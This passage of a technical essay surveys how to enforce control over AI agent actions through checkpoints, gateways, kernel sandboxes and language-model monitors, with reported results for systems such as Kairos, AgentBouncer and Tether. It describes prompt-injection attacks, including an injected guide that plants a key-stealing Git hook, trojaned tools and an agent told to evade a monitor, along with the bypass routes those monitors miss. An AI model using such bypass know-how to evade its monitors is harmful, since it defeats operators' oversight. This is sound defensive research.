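Much of this is still argument. Tallam built and measured only the decision engine, with simulated agents and enforcement planes:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Delegation never increases authority | Measured: correct on 5,000 random chains, and the engine rejected 5,000 attempts to add authority |
| Decisions are fast | Measured: about 5 to 15 microseconds on average, with 32 policy clauses |
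| Partial records still bound what an agent did | Measured: 1,000 synthetic workflows |
| The engine is present at all seven points | Argued |
| Six interruption types are enough | Argued |
| The design stops seven kinds of threat | Argued from case studies, with a few replayed in code |
| Better control leads to more useful deployment | Argued |

The speed figure covers the decision alone. Tallam estimates that issuing a short-lived credential takes tens of milliseconds, which is thousands of times longer.

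### Three systems that check before acting

OpenAgentFlow, CUGA and Agenra each implement part of such a pipeline, and they differ in what they check.

OpenAgentFlow converts screen actions, API calls and tool calls into one format, the AgentEvent. Its nine fields are the session, agent, channel, action type, target, content, provenance (where the data came from), other context and time. Explicit rules handle the clear cases. A second stage compares the content with sensitive values that appeared earlier in the session, and language models evaluate the remaining cases. The system allows, denies, rewrites or escalates each action.

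An AgentEvent resembles an action descriptor, but OpenAgentFlow uses it only for the check. If the check allows the action, OpenAgentFlow runs it in its original format. A mistake in converting the action to an AgentEvent can therefore cause the system to approve one thing and run another, which was the weakness in the shell-command checks of Mistral Vibe and Roo Code. Executing from the descriptor avoids this mismatch, although the pipeline must still translate the descriptor correctly into the payment service's format.

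CUGA has five checkpoints, and only two of them can stop an action. Intent Guard blocks a forbidden request before the agent starts on it. Tool Approval scans the code the agent has written and pauses if it finds a call to a sensitive tool. Playbook adds step-by-step instructions to the prompt and Tool Guide adds advice to tool descriptions, but the model can ignore both. Output Formatter shapes the final answer.

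In CUGA's demonstration, Intent Guard blocks a request to delete every contact in a customer database. A reworded request gets past it, but Tool Approval then pauses the agent before the deletion. This is a good reason to check the action as well as the request. Scanning code is still weaker than checking the call itself, because some of the call's arguments may not be set until the code runs.

Agenra checks the call, including the stored values it will use. In its main example, an agent is allowed to send the public part of a report to Alice once. Agenra's monitor confirms that the text came from the approved filtering tool and that the address came from the company directory. It then uses up the quota and the approval before the tool runs. The core that makes these decisions is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs about the code.

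### What the tests measured

Chen and colleagues tested OpenAgentFlow on the same 300 cases as AgentSpec. It blocked 164 of the 172 actions that the policy forbade and wrongly blocked 10 of the 128 harmless ones. It made 282 correct decisions in total, compared with 279 for AgentSpec with history, so the common event format added little beyond the history on this test.

The public benchmark AgentDojo-Traj gives better evidence because its cases come from other researchers. On it, OpenAgentFlow caught 340 of 352 unsafe actions and interfered with 17 of 868 safe ones. Chen and colleagues also gave every case directly to the language model that OpenAgentFlow uses for its hardest decisions. The model alone caught 347 unsafe actions but interfered with 99 safe ones. Chen and colleagues present this as evidence that the staged design is better. For most offices it would be, but an operator who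 worries mainly about missed attacks might prefer the model alone.

Performance was lower on live Android software. In 98 usable runs, OpenAgentFlow blocked 82.5% of attacks and 3.45% of harmless actions.

The CUGA tests measured whether the agent finished its tasks correctly. With three models, the policies raised the success rate on 27 insurance tasks from 70–81% to 96–100%. On 26 back-office tasks, the rate rose from 28.5–50% to 66–82%. Shlomov and colleagues attribute the back-office gains to Intent Guard, Tool Guide and Playbook policies, which helped the agent decline questions it couldn't answer, avoid unreliable services and follow the right procedure. These results support Tallam's view that control can make an agent more useful, but they don't show how many forbidden actions CUGA would stop.

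Agenra's live trials compared an agent with no guard, one with a handwritten guard, and one with Agenra. Without a guard, attacks led a Qwen model to send the confidential report in 15 of 20 runs and a Hermes model to send it in 1 of 20. With either guard, neither model sent it. But the attacks still disrupted the real task, which Qwen completed in only 5 of 20 runs and Hermes in 10 of 20, with or without a guard. In separate GitHub trials with Claude models, no attack succeeded even without a guard, so those trials could not show a security benefit.

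When the researchers later replayed recorded calls, the handwritten guard did better on five, which it would have refused and Agenra's policy would have admitted. Agenra's enforcement code had worked correctly, but the policy required a public text without requiring that it come from the filtering tool, as the task needed. After the researchers added that rule, Agenra rejected all five calls.

### What the Lean proofs leave trusted

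The proofs cover the logic of Agenra's core. They show, for example, that each approval permits at most one dispatch and that an argument has the origin its rule requires. They rest on several assumptions about everything around the core:

- Python code translates the policy correctly, passes calls to the core accurately, and then runs exactly the call that the core checked.
- Tools have only the effects that their declarations list, and data sources carry the right labels.
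- Reviewers and content scanners judge correctly.
- Lean's own compiler and runtime work as they should.
- The monitor handles one call at a time.

For a platform with plugins, the Python code is the biggest concern. Agenra separates the agent from the monitor by controlling which Python objects the agent can use, but Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't isolate arbitrary Python code. A plugin in the same process could bypass the core even if the core's logic is flawless. The proofs are valuable for what is hardest to test, such as long sequences of calls that share quotas, but the rest still needs operating-system enforcement.

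### Retries, timeouts and duplicates

Suppose the pipeline sends Anna's refund to the payment service and gets no answer. The service may have paid the customer, or it may never have received the request. If the pipeline tries again, the customer could be paid twice and receive 960 euros.

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label sent with the request. A service that receives the same key twice returns the first result instead of paying again. Tallam includes this key in the state that a platform should save when it commits an action. The pipeline should create the key when it writes the intention and reuse it for every retry, because a model retrying after an error may well generate a new one. If the payment service doesn't support keys, the pipeline can look up the order's refunds before it retries, and pass the case to a person if it's still unclear whether the refund went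 through.

Agenra deducts the quota and uses up the approval before the tool runs, and restores neither if the tool fails, so one approval can never send two emails after a timeout. But a harmless failure, such as a mail server that is briefly offline, also uses up the approval, and somebody has to approve the email again. Dyad, an open-source app builder that Shivakumar and colleagues examined, instead restores a user's message quota when a message fails. That is reasonable for free messages, but the pipeline should restore a spending allowance only after confirming that no payment took place. A retry under the same key continues the same attempt, so it needs no new approval.

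The written intention also helps the pipeline recover from a crash. When the pipeline restarts, it finds intentions without outcomes and uses their keys to look up the results in the payment service. If a refund goes through but the pipeline can't write the outcome, it should block further refunds on that order until its records match the payment service's.

Partial failure is harder to handle. Anna's task might also include cancelling the machine's warranty and emailing the customer, and any step can fail after another has succeeded. Tallam borrows database research's saga pattern, which pairs each step with one that compensates for it, such as reinstating the warranty. Nobody can unsend an email or quietly reverse a payment, so it makes sense to cancel the warranty first, pay the refund next and send the email last, once its contents are true. Tallam lists compensation when several agents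 work at once as an open problem.

Even when nothing fails, two agents can miss a required approval by proposing actions at the same time. If both propose a 160-euro refund on the same order, each check may count only 160 euros, and neither will require approval. The lock in the pseudocode makes the second proposal wait, so its check counts both refunds, 320 euros in total.

Finally, the supervisor may not answer. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends a time limit after which the request goes to a second reviewer or falls back to a safe default, which for a refund would be not to pay.

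### A bottleneck and a single point of failure

Measurements suggest that checking rules adds little delay, although a common objection to using one pipeline for everything is that it will be slow. Tallam's engine takes microseconds to reach a decision, while a typical agent action takes between 100 milliseconds and several seconds, according to Tallam. In OpenAgentFlow's two rule-based stages, 99% of decisions took less than half a millisecond. A language model as judge would add more delay, which is a reason to send it only the unclear cases.

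Waiting for a lock could matter more. Agenra handles one call at a time, which is fine for one agent with one task but would cause delays in a shop with hundreds of agents. The pipeline can instead lock each order separately, so that refunds on different orders don't wait for each other.

Human review is the main bottleneck. Kaptein and colleagues point out that a fleet of agents produces more approval requests than anyone can meaningfully review. AWS recommends three tiers of oversight. The agent performs low-risk, reversible actions alone, keeps the operator informed during medium-risk actions, and waits for approval before high-risk or irreversible ones. The shop's 200-euro threshold is a simple version of this.

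The objection about failure is stronger. A pipeline that fails closed stops every refund when it goes down. The shop can run several copies, since the design requires one set of rules and one way to act but doesn't require a single machine. But the copies must share their totals and used approvals. A copy that loses contact with the others has to refuse refunds or risk paying twice, so the shop must accept some loss of service to keep the guarantee.

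An attacker who controls the pipeline controls every decision, which Tallam accepts would be catastrophic. Tallam replies that decisions are reproducible, so an auditor can rerun the recorded inputs and find any decisions that don't match the policy. That works only if the attacker can't also falsify the records, and it finds the damage afterwards. If each service made its own decisions instead, none would see the whole history or delegation chain.

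The two approaches can work together. The shop can decide refunds in the pipeline and also set a limit of 500 euros per refund at the payment service. A refusal at any point still blocks the refund. A compromised pipeline could then issue many wrong refunds, but none above 500 euros.

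## Where the checkpoint stands and how other routes are closed

The pipeline controls the shop's refunds only if no other route leads to the payment service. An operator can look for other routes by drawing the platform as a graph. Each node is a component or an effect, and an arrow from A to B means A can act on B or cause it. The checkpoint is non-bypassable if every path from an extension point to an effect passes through it.

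Listing every path is impractical on a large platform, but there is an equivalent test. Delete the checkpoint and its arrows, then follow the remaining arrows from each extension point. Any effect that is still reachable has a bypass path leading to it. For a graph G with extension points P, effects F and checkpoint c:

```
c is non-bypassable  ⇔  in G − c, no f in F is reachable from any p in P
```

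A platform on which nothing works would pass too, so *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) also requires at least one working route to the action.

### A plugin with its own web client

Suppose the returns plugin orders postage labels from a courier, and its author gave it a web client for the purpose. Somebody also once pasted the shop's payment key into the plugin's settings. The graph looks like this, with effects in brackets:

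```
model            → checkpoint
order page       → checkpoint
returns plugin   → checkpoint
returns plugin   → web client
checkpoint       → payment service
checkpoint       → courier's server
web client       → payment service
web client       → courier's server
payment service  → [refund paid]
courier's server → [customer's address disclosed]
```

With the checkpoint deleted, the model and the order page reach nothing, but the plugin still reaches both effects through its web client.

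Taking away the payment key removes the arrow from the web client to the payment service, which rejects requests without a key. The plugin can still disclose addresses, because the courier's server accepts data from anyone. Blocking the plugin's outbound connections removes the arrow to the courier's server. The plugin then has to propose each label order to the checkpoint, which sends the address to the courier if the policy allows it. The shop still gets its labels, and the deletion test finds no bypass path.

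Blocking the network alone would have closed both paths. Removing the key is still worthwhile, because the plugin could otherwise write it to a file that another program with network access reads. The drawing above has no arrow for that file. Missing arrows are the main reason this test gives wrong results, and the easiest to forget are those for delayed effects. For example, a plugin that can edit a scheduled job's script can reach whatever the job can reach when it runs next week.

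Formal work on agents has the same difficulty. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, call the set of available actions closed for an action if the system either authorizes or denies every path that could produce an equivalent effect. Their promise of no bypass covers only actions that have passed an audit of this property. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) proves that two supported routes to an equivalent effect face the same policy. But the proof assumes that mediation covers the complete surface, which an operator has to establish.

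### Three positions for the checkpoint

According to Mellafe Zuvic, the same decision function can run inside the application, in a proxy beside it or in a central gateway, with the same security property as long as every call with an effect passes through the function. That is true, but the function's location determines how hard it is to ensure that every such call passes through it and how much information about each action is available to the checkpoint.

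| Position | What it can inspect | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook in the agent framework | Tool, arguments, the user's task and the conversation | Anything a plugin does without a tool call | Very little time, but separate work for each framework |
| Gateway in front of the tools | The operation, the record and its fields, and the response | Calls that go around it, and what a tool does internally | About a millisecond per call, plus a translator for each service |
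| Operating-system boundary | Every file operation, connection and program start | The purpose of the action | From about two milliseconds per operation to most of a minute per task |

A hook in the framework has the most context, including which document the model had just read and what the user asked for. But it covers only the actions that developers route through it, just as OpenAgentFlow checks only instrumented actions, and it depends on the framework's scheduler. *Stop Means Stop* argues that a framework can't combine three things: a pause that stops all effects, parallel branches that cause effects within one step, and enforcement by that step's own schedule. To keep such a pause, the framework has to run those branches one at a time or hold their effects at an admission point outside the schedule. The framework's developers could build that admission point, but an operator who uses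 several frameworks would then depend on each framework's developers getting it right.

A gateway is a separate service through which tool calls leave the host. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must summarise one engineering project's issues but holds a credential that can read many projects. The paper's gateway translates each call into typed objects, such as "list the issues of project X". The gateway can then narrow the query before forwarding it, and remove records or fields from the response before the model reads it. The data owner sets the maximum permission, and the agent's builder can only reduce it.

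Millstone and colleagues work at Redpanda Data, which runs a production version of the design. They tested a simplified version in 3,621 trials on imitations of the workplace services Jira and ServiceNow. A trial failed if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change went through. In the main comparison, the failure rate fell from 57.6% to 0.2%. The share of requests the agents fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%, but the share of trials with useful work and no leak rose by about 22 percentage points. In four answers, the model worked out a protected value it had never received. The researchers assumed that every call went through the gateway, so the trials tested the gateway's decisions but not whether calls could bypass it.

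The gateway also can't check what a tool does once it is running. *AgentKernel* (2026) points out that a tool whose arguments pass inspection can still start other programs or open resources that it never declared. The operating system can stop both, because a program needs the kernel (the core that controls files, memory and devices) to start another program or open a file or connection.

The kernel has little information about what these requests are for, though. A refund and a label order both appear as an encrypted connection to some address. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this a semantic gap, in which people write policy at one level of abstraction and software enforces it at another. It compares this to a web browser, where the operating system can limit which folders the browser writes to, but only the browser can control which cookies go to which website.

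*AgentKernel* combines the two levels. It evaluates the tool call, including who requested it and where its data came from, then uses the result to compute a list of permitted system calls, which it installs in the kernel before the tool's process starts. This seems the right general arrangement for a platform with plugins. In the shop, the gateway would apply the refund rules, and the operating system would block every route out of the plugin except the gateway. A coding agent that runs arbitrary shell commands offers fewer typed operations to inspect, so the platform has to make more of its decisions at the operating-system boundary.

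### Making the gateway the only exit

The payment key should exist only in the gateway's process. When a tool has to contact a service directly, for example to upload a large file, the gateway can issue a credential for that one action. For a refund, the credential should name the order, the amount and the card as well as expire quickly, because a tool holding a token that permits "payments" for five minutes can issue many refunds in that time.

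*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives each action a capability that names the destination, operation, budget and expiry. The gate records in a ledger that the capability has been used, receives a lease, and runs the action only with that lease. The ledger ensures that two simultaneous attempts can't both use the same capability. In 400 coding episodes, the agent completed 231 tasks safely and no unauthorized action got through. The design relies on every effect passing through the gate.

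Denying outbound connections by default meets that condition for the network. *Stop Means Stop* tested two ways of doing this on Linux. One puts the tool in a private network that contains only the gate. The other uses eBPF, which lets small programs run inside the kernel, to reject every connection except those to the gate's address. All five Python frameworks in the study still worked with the gate inside the private network, and a tool that tried to bypass the gate could not connect.

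If a developer forgets to route a tool through the gate, network denial makes the tool fail the first time anyone uses it, so the developer has to fix the omission. Without network denial, the tool would work and its effects would go unchecked, possibly for months.

Files, local connections between programs, and shared memory need to be handled separately. In *Stop Means Stop*, a stand-in tool used all three to get around the gate, and a filter on system calls then blocked them. That filter forbids every file write, which is too strict for many tools. Linux's Landlock feature can allow writes only in the tool's own folder.

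A plugin also needs its own process, under an account that can't read the host's memory or files. WebAssembly, a portable format for compiled programs, is a more restrictive alternative. A WebAssembly module has its own memory and can call only the functions that the host passes to it. If the host passes only `propose(action)`, the plugin can act outside its own memory only by proposing actions to the host. Adding a general-purpose function for web requests because a plugin's author asked for one would let the plugin reach the web without going through the checkpoint.

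### Kairos: holding effects until their purpose is clearer

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) runs the entire agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine, and puts the monitor outside it. The agent can reach the outside only through a file channel, a network channel and the user's terminal. Tool calls, shell commands and scripts the agent wrote all arrive at the monitor as file operations and web requests. Kairos therefore works with closed-source agents and needs no cooperation from them.

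Its answer to the semantic gap is to wait. In one example, an agent sets up a code repository by following a guide from the web, and the guide tells it to add a script that Git will run before every commit. Plenty of legitimate projects have such scripts. Kairos proceeds as follows:

1. The policy finds no rule against the write, but the operator has not declared the guide a trusted source. It defers the decision.
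2. Kairos stages the script in a separate layer over the working folder. The agent can use the script, while the real folder stays as it was.
3. The agent carries on and makes a commit, which runs the script. The script tries to send a private key to an outside server, and the policy refuses.
4. A reviewer, by default a language model, examines the deferred write together with what followed and discards the script. Kairos tells the agent that the write did not take effect.

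If the script had only tidied the code's formatting, the reviewer could have released it into the real folder. The reviewer can release only what the policy deferred and can't override a refusal.

Kairos can't stage a web request because it doesn't control the other party's computer. If a request would change something there, Kairos holds it and gives the agent a stand-in response. If the agent needs the real response, as when it fetches a page, the reviewer has to decide before the request is sent.

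The tests used prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads. AgentDyn has more open-ended tasks than AgentDojo, and in AutoDojo the attacker rewrites each injection over six rounds to get past the defence.

| Benchmark | Attack success, without → with Kairos | Tasks completed when not under attack, without → with Kairos |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 47.0% → 2.7% | 82.7% → 85.1% |
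| AgentDyn | 37.8% → 1.7% | 53.3% → 51.7% |
| AutoDojo | 52.4% → 8.8% | 66.7% → 65.3% |

Under attack on AgentDyn, the agent completed 37.1% of tasks with Kairos, compared with 55.5% without a defence, because later steps often depended on effects that Kairos had deferred. Deferring effects was still much better than refusing them. A strict version that refused everything Kairos would have deferred stopped about as many attacks on AgentDojo but completed only 42.7% of harmless tasks.

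Kairos added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 to each web request. The reviewer's model calls increased token use by 17.7% on harmless runs and 33.6% under attack.

The attack figures are limited evidence about the boundary, because these benchmarks simulate their tools in memory and there was no virtual machine to guard. Hempel and colleagues used an adapter that passed each simulated call to the monitor with the tool's name and arguments. At a real boundary, the policy would have only paths, addresses and content. The results are good evidence for the rule of releasing, refusing or deferring, but the claim that nothing escapes depends on the design of the virtual machine.

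### AgentBouncer: a language model that judges system calls

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) intercepts system calls one at a time. The kernel suspends a tool's request to open a file or start a program until AgentBouncer responds. AgentBouncer first looks for an earlier decision on the same request in the current run. It then checks a fixed profile of 60 permissions, such as running standard system programs, followed by any broader permissions it granted earlier, such as access to a whole temporary folder. If none of these applies, a language model judges whether the request is safe and whether the task needs it.

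A denied request fails with an ordinary permission error, so the rest of the tool can often continue. Network traffic must pass through a proxy, which decrypts web requests and shows their address and content to the model.

Joos and Pradel combined 85 harmful goals with four delivery methods to create 340 attacks, each embedded in a real software-repair task. One method closely resembles the plugin problem, giving the agent a tool that does its advertised job but also secretly does something harmful. All 85 of these attacks succeeded without supervision, and six succeeded with AgentBouncer. AgentSpec, the rule-based monitor from the OpenAgentFlow comparison, let 89% through because the tool call itself looked harmless. If an operator doesn't trust a tool's code, checking calls to it is not enough.

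AgentBouncer reduced the success rate across all 340 attacks from 99.4% to 10.6%. Without attacks, the agent completed essentially the same share of tasks with AgentBouncer (72.9%) as without it (71.5%). The average task took 108 seconds instead of 60 and cost about a third of a cent more. The language model made about 8 of some 28,000 decisions per task.

When Joos and Pradel removed the language model and denied everything outside the fixed profile, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 8.2% of its tasks. The strict version of Kairos failed in the same way. A fixed policy can stop the attacks, but it can't cover in advance everything an open-ended coding task will need.

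Most of the 36 successful attacks consisted of steps that aren't clearly harmful by themselves, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. The model also doesn't receive the text a program writes to a file, so it sometimes approved writes with harmful content. Two attacks succeeded because AgentBouncer reused an earlier decision too broadly, which is the risk Saltzer and Schroeder saw in stored results.

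AgentBouncer's interception comes close to meeting Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the monitor, but the language model does not meet his requirement that the monitor be small enough to test completely. A language model suits work whose needs nobody can list in advance. The shop can list its refund rules, so it has no reason to accept a model's judgement about refunds.

### Tether: proofs about what a command did

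*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each shell command on a disposable layer over the file system, observes what it does, and only then decides whether to keep the changes. In the paper's example, an agent uploads a status report, copies a confidential server list into it, and uploads it again. The two uploads are the same command, but only the first is acceptable.

Tether records the system calls of each command and holds its web requests at a proxy. It translates these calls and requests into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as "read", "copy" and "upload". A policy engine written in Lean checks these actions against labels on the files. Copying the server list gives the report the label "sensitive", so the engine denies the second upload, and Tether discards the held request. When Tether can't determine where data went, it assumes the worst. For example, if a program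 reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as derived from the first.

Because the policy is written in Lean, Sistla and colleagues could prove properties of it. For their 24-rule benchmark policy, they proved seven that hold for action sequences of any length, including that data labelled secret never leaves the local network. They also proved that adding a permissive rule to a policy can't cancel an existing denial.

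The proofs start from abstract actions, so they depend on ordinary code to translate system calls into those actions correctly. If that code overlooks a way of copying a file, the label doesn't follow the data. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation by generating random chains of file operations, carrying out each step by a randomly chosen method, and comparing Tether's decisions and labels with the expected ones. They also told an agent to get past the monitor, and it succeeded in 40% of attempts against the first version. After they fixed gaps such as the handling of hard links (additional names for the same file), it succeeded in none against the third version.

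The main test replayed recorded sessions from two collections of coding and administration tasks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. It compared Tether with Auto Mode, Claude Code's language-model monitor.

| Monitor | Harmful sessions blocked, of 344 | Harmless sessions wrongly blocked, of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

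The perfect score covers only sessions that Tether can model, in which every action runs in the foreground and leaves a trace. Sistla and colleagues say that 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest sessions and 22.1% of LinuxArena sessions would require somebody to judge content, such as whether a change to a permitted file is malicious. Tether could intercept another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, but only by stopping or questioning all background processes and database access, which developers whose projects use a database would not accept for long.

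They also adjusted the policy until it no longer blocked too many harmless benchmark sessions, so its error rate on unfamiliar work would probably be higher. Replayed sessions can't show whether an agent would still finish its task after a denial. The paper gives no figure for overhead but reports that the tool for recording system calls slowed the experiments considerably.

### Finding the routes that nobody drew

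The search for missing arrows starts with an inventory of functions that produce effects. For the shop, these would include `pay_refund`, `send_mail` and `order_label`, and general functions that open a connection, write a file or start a program. Each function is listed with the check that must come before it. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) builds such a list into the system. Each kind of action belongs to exactly one of five decision points, and the system denies any kind that isn't listed, following the principle of fail-safe defaults.

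Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can then look for paths that reach a listed function without the check. Researchers developed this for Linux Security Modules, a framework of authorization checks that developers had placed by hand throughout the Linux kernel. *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement* (Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger, 2002) used data types to find missing checks. An object such as an open file started with the type "unchecked" and became "checked" only after an authorization check had examined it. Functions that performed sensitive operations accepted only checked objects, so a missing check appeared as a type error.

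The analysis found several potential vulnerabilities. The researchers showed that one was exploitable, and later kernels included the fix. The analysis also produced many false alarms at first and could miss real errors. The web edition of Zhang (2002) describes a case in which the tool would infer that an object had been checked when it had not. The team had not yet corrected this error.

A new platform can use the same idea from the start. The shop's `pay_refund` could accept only a value of type `AuthorizedRefund`, which only the checkpoint can create. Code that passes a plain order number and amount wouldn't compile.

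A companion paper, *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* (Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang, 2002), compares checks deep inside the kernel with checks at the system-call boundary. The inner checks are faster and more secure, but it is harder to verify that they cover everything. Agent platforms face a similar choice between checks scattered through many tools and a check at one narrow exit.

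*Runtime Verification of Linux Kernel Security Module* (2020) describes a later analysis that goes further by looking for a hook on every kernel path from a system call to a flow of information. *ACMiner* (2019), a study of Android, notes that there is still no definitive list of which operations need a check. Researchers therefore often look for inconsistencies. If nine functions that delete a customer's data check permission and a tenth does not, the tenth is suspicious. This method would not find a check that all ten lack.

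Build rules are cruder but easy to adopt. The shop can set its build to fail whenever code outside the checkpoint imports the payment client, a web client or a function that starts programs. *Stop Means Stop* includes a tool like this, but the tool can't follow calls whose target the program chooses while running, and it doesn't look inside third-party libraries. Such rules mostly catch mistakes by the platform's own developers. The sandbox has to contain plugins that arrive as finished programs and code that a model generates after the build.

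Finally, the operator can install a test plugin that tries to cause harmless effects directly:

| Attempt | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Connect to a test server that the operator runs | The server receives nothing |
| Write a marker file outside the plugin's folder | No file appears |
| Read a dummy key from the host's settings | The plugin gets an error |
| Start another program that repeats these attempts | They all fail again |
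| Propose a one-cent test refund through the checkpoint | The refund succeeds and leaves a record |

The last attempt is there to catch a platform that passes only because nothing works. The operator should also run the plugin once with the protections off, when all the direct attempts ought to succeed. Otherwise, if the test server's address were mistyped, the attempts would fail and the platform would look secure. *Stop Means Stop* takes a similar precaution by confirming that the kernel enforces folder permissions at all before testing them.

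Checking results at the receiving end is better than relying on the plugin's error messages. In Joos and Pradel's tests, one rival monitor killed processes after detecting harmful behavior, but sometimes part of a request had already reached the attacker's server. A platform's own tests should also run in every mode it supports, including automated jobs and startup. A test with a user at the screen would not reveal Claude Code's exception for non-interactive sessions.

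A test plugin tests only the routes its author thought of. Comparing the shop's records with the payment service's list of refunds can reveal other routes, but only after someone has used them.

*Stop Means Stop* mathematically verified a model of its gate's logic and compared the model with the running code over 12 million operations. This work exposed two real defects, one of which could have released the same effect twice. But the theorem applies only if every effect waits for the gate's permission, and the proof can't show that a particular platform meets this condition.

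A closed graph also does not prevent misuse of the permitted route. The returns plugin is allowed to order labels through the checkpoint, and each order includes a field for delivery notes. If the policy does not check that field, the plugin can put a customer's purchase history in it, and the checkpoint will send it to the courier.

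## What a plugin may load, declare and change

Once the side routes are closed, the returns plugin can do only what the shop lets it propose. The shop has to decide which proposals to allow and make sure that the code making them has been reviewed. Both the code and the allowed proposals can change after installation, because the author publishes updates, the plugin's server can offer new tools, and some platforms let a plugin change the permission rules.

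### From review to removal

Suppose the shop's reviewer reads version 1.0 of the returns plugin and writes down what it may do:

```
plugin:       returns 1.0
digest:       c41e07…            # covers every file, dependencies included
tools:        find_order, order_label
may propose:  read an order, order a postage label
hooks:        check_address, before order_label
network:      none
```

A digest is a short value computed from the files, and any change to a file changes it. The platform then checks the plugin against this entry for as long as the shop uses it:

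| Step | What the platform verifies | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Review | The plugin's job needs every power on the list | Reject the plugin |
| Installation | The downloaded files match the digest | Abort |
| Loading | The files on disk still match it | Leave the plugin off |
| Registration | Every tool and hook appears in the entry | Withhold the tool or hook |
| Update | Somebody reviewed the new files, and they need no new powers | Keep the old version and ask |
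| Removal | No tool, hook, credential or saved permission remains | Block the leftover and report it |

**Review and installation.** OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* tells plugin authors to request only the access they need, a standard reviewers can apply. For plugins distributed as zip files, Claude Code can check that the file being installed is the one that was reviewed. According to Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace*, a catalogue entry can include an optional digest of the archive, and Claude Code refuses to install a file that doesn't match it.

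Claude Code can pin a plugin to one commit, but it can pin a Git-hosted catalogue only to a branch or tag. Whoever controls the catalogue can therefore change the plugin and its pin together. An operator who wants a fixed set of plugins can host a copy of the catalogue and, as Anthropic describes, restrict which other marketplaces users may add. Claude Code also accepts plugins that a local command regenerates each session. These have no fixed content to review, so a strict operator should turn that option off.

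**Loading.** Files can change between installation and use, so the platform should repeat the check every time it loads the plugin. Claude Code, for example, reserves certain marketplace names for Anthropic and checks them at every load. Before version 2.1.205, a catalogue that already held a reserved name kept loading.

Codex enforces its review of hooks with a hash of each hook's definition, according to OpenAI's *Hooks*. Datadog Security Labs points out that the review doesn't cover the contents of files the definition refers to. Those files therefore need their own hashes.

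Two servers can each offer a tool called `search`, and the servers themselves may share a name. Model Context Protocol therefore recommends that hosts distinguish such tools, for example with a prefix. Claude Code includes the plugin's name in each tool's full name. As a result, a hook that an operator wrote for the short name never runs, and an observer can't distinguish this from a hook that ran and found no problem. Claude Code warns about deny and ask rules that match no known tool, but it exempts names containing an underscore, which includes the full names of all MCP tools.

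A server may also change its tool list later and notify the host, which fetches the new list. The host should compare the fetched definitions with the reviewed ones and withhold any tool that is new or changed. Otherwise a remote server could add a tool without going through the plugin's update process.

**Update.** The platform may install a reviewed update without asking the shop only if the new version needs no powers beyond those the shop has already accepted. Version 1.1 of the returns plugin fixes a bug in the address check and needs no new powers, so the platform installs it. Version 1.2 also proposes refunds, so the platform keeps 1.1 running and asks the shop about that addition. Sending addresses to a second courier would also count as a new power, even if the tool were still called `order_label`.

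An update that adds no powers still needs a review, because the new code can misuse the powers the plugin already has, for instance by filling the delivery notes with purchase histories. But the operator shouldn't have to decide on most updates. If 30 plugins each publish an update once a month, asking the operator every time would mean 360 requests a year. If one update in twenty adds a power, asking only about those would mean 18 a year.

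One small part of Claude Code's installer is a good model for this kind of consent. Some private servers require a short-lived token for downloads, and a catalogue entry can name a command that obtains one. Anthropic says Claude Code shows the user the command and the download address, and refuses to continue if either has changed by the time the user accepts. Automatic updates never run the command, so the user has to update the plugin by hand.

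If a plugin declares a version number, Claude Code updates the plugin only when that number changes. If its author replaces the archive and its digest but forgets to change the number, every user stays on the old copy. This keeps out unreviewed code but can also block a security fix.

To remove a plugin, the platform has to delete the plugin's files and any permission rules the plugin saved while running, without changing the operator's rules. Deleting the files is easy, but the platform can reliably tell the two sets of rules apart only if it recorded who wrote each one.

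### What a risk label can decide

The author of an MCP tool can attach four labels, which the protocol calls hints. Model Context Protocol (2026) set out their meaning, defaults and uses in a March blog post:

| Hint | Meaning if true | If missing | Possible use by the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | Assume false | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | Changes may destroy something, not just add to it | Assume true | Show a warning first |
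| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call has no further effect | Assume false | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool reaches outside parties | Assume true | Treat the output as untrusted |

The defaults are set for the worst case, so an unlabelled tool should get full scrutiny. Many servers omit the labels, but hosts vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

Sources also define the labels differently. In the protocol's post, "destructive" is the opposite of "additive", while in OpenAI's *Build an MCP server* it covers outcomes that are irreversible or hard to reverse. An email to a customer is additive under the first definition but destructive under the second, because it adds a message that nobody can take back.

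OpenAI explains that the labels help ChatGPT and Codex choose which confirmations to request, but do not replace authorization, validation or confirmation in the server. Authorization depends on who is calling a tool and on what data, and a label describes only the tool. For example, `find_order` is read-only, but Anna may still not be allowed to look up another branch's orders. The server has to check her permission on every request, and OpenAI tells developers never to leave that decision to the model.

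Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original design review how a client could use a flag it can't trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant, argued that clients should ignore flags from untrusted servers. The specification calls the flags hints and lets each client decide how much weight to give them.

Ignoring them altogether seems too strict, because the two directions of error have different costs. A false warning costs somebody a click, while a false reassurance can let through a payment. A safe rule treats them differently:

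```
unverified label:  scrutiny = the stricter of (default, label)
verified label:    scrutiny = label
operator's rules:  apply in both cases, and the strictest result wins
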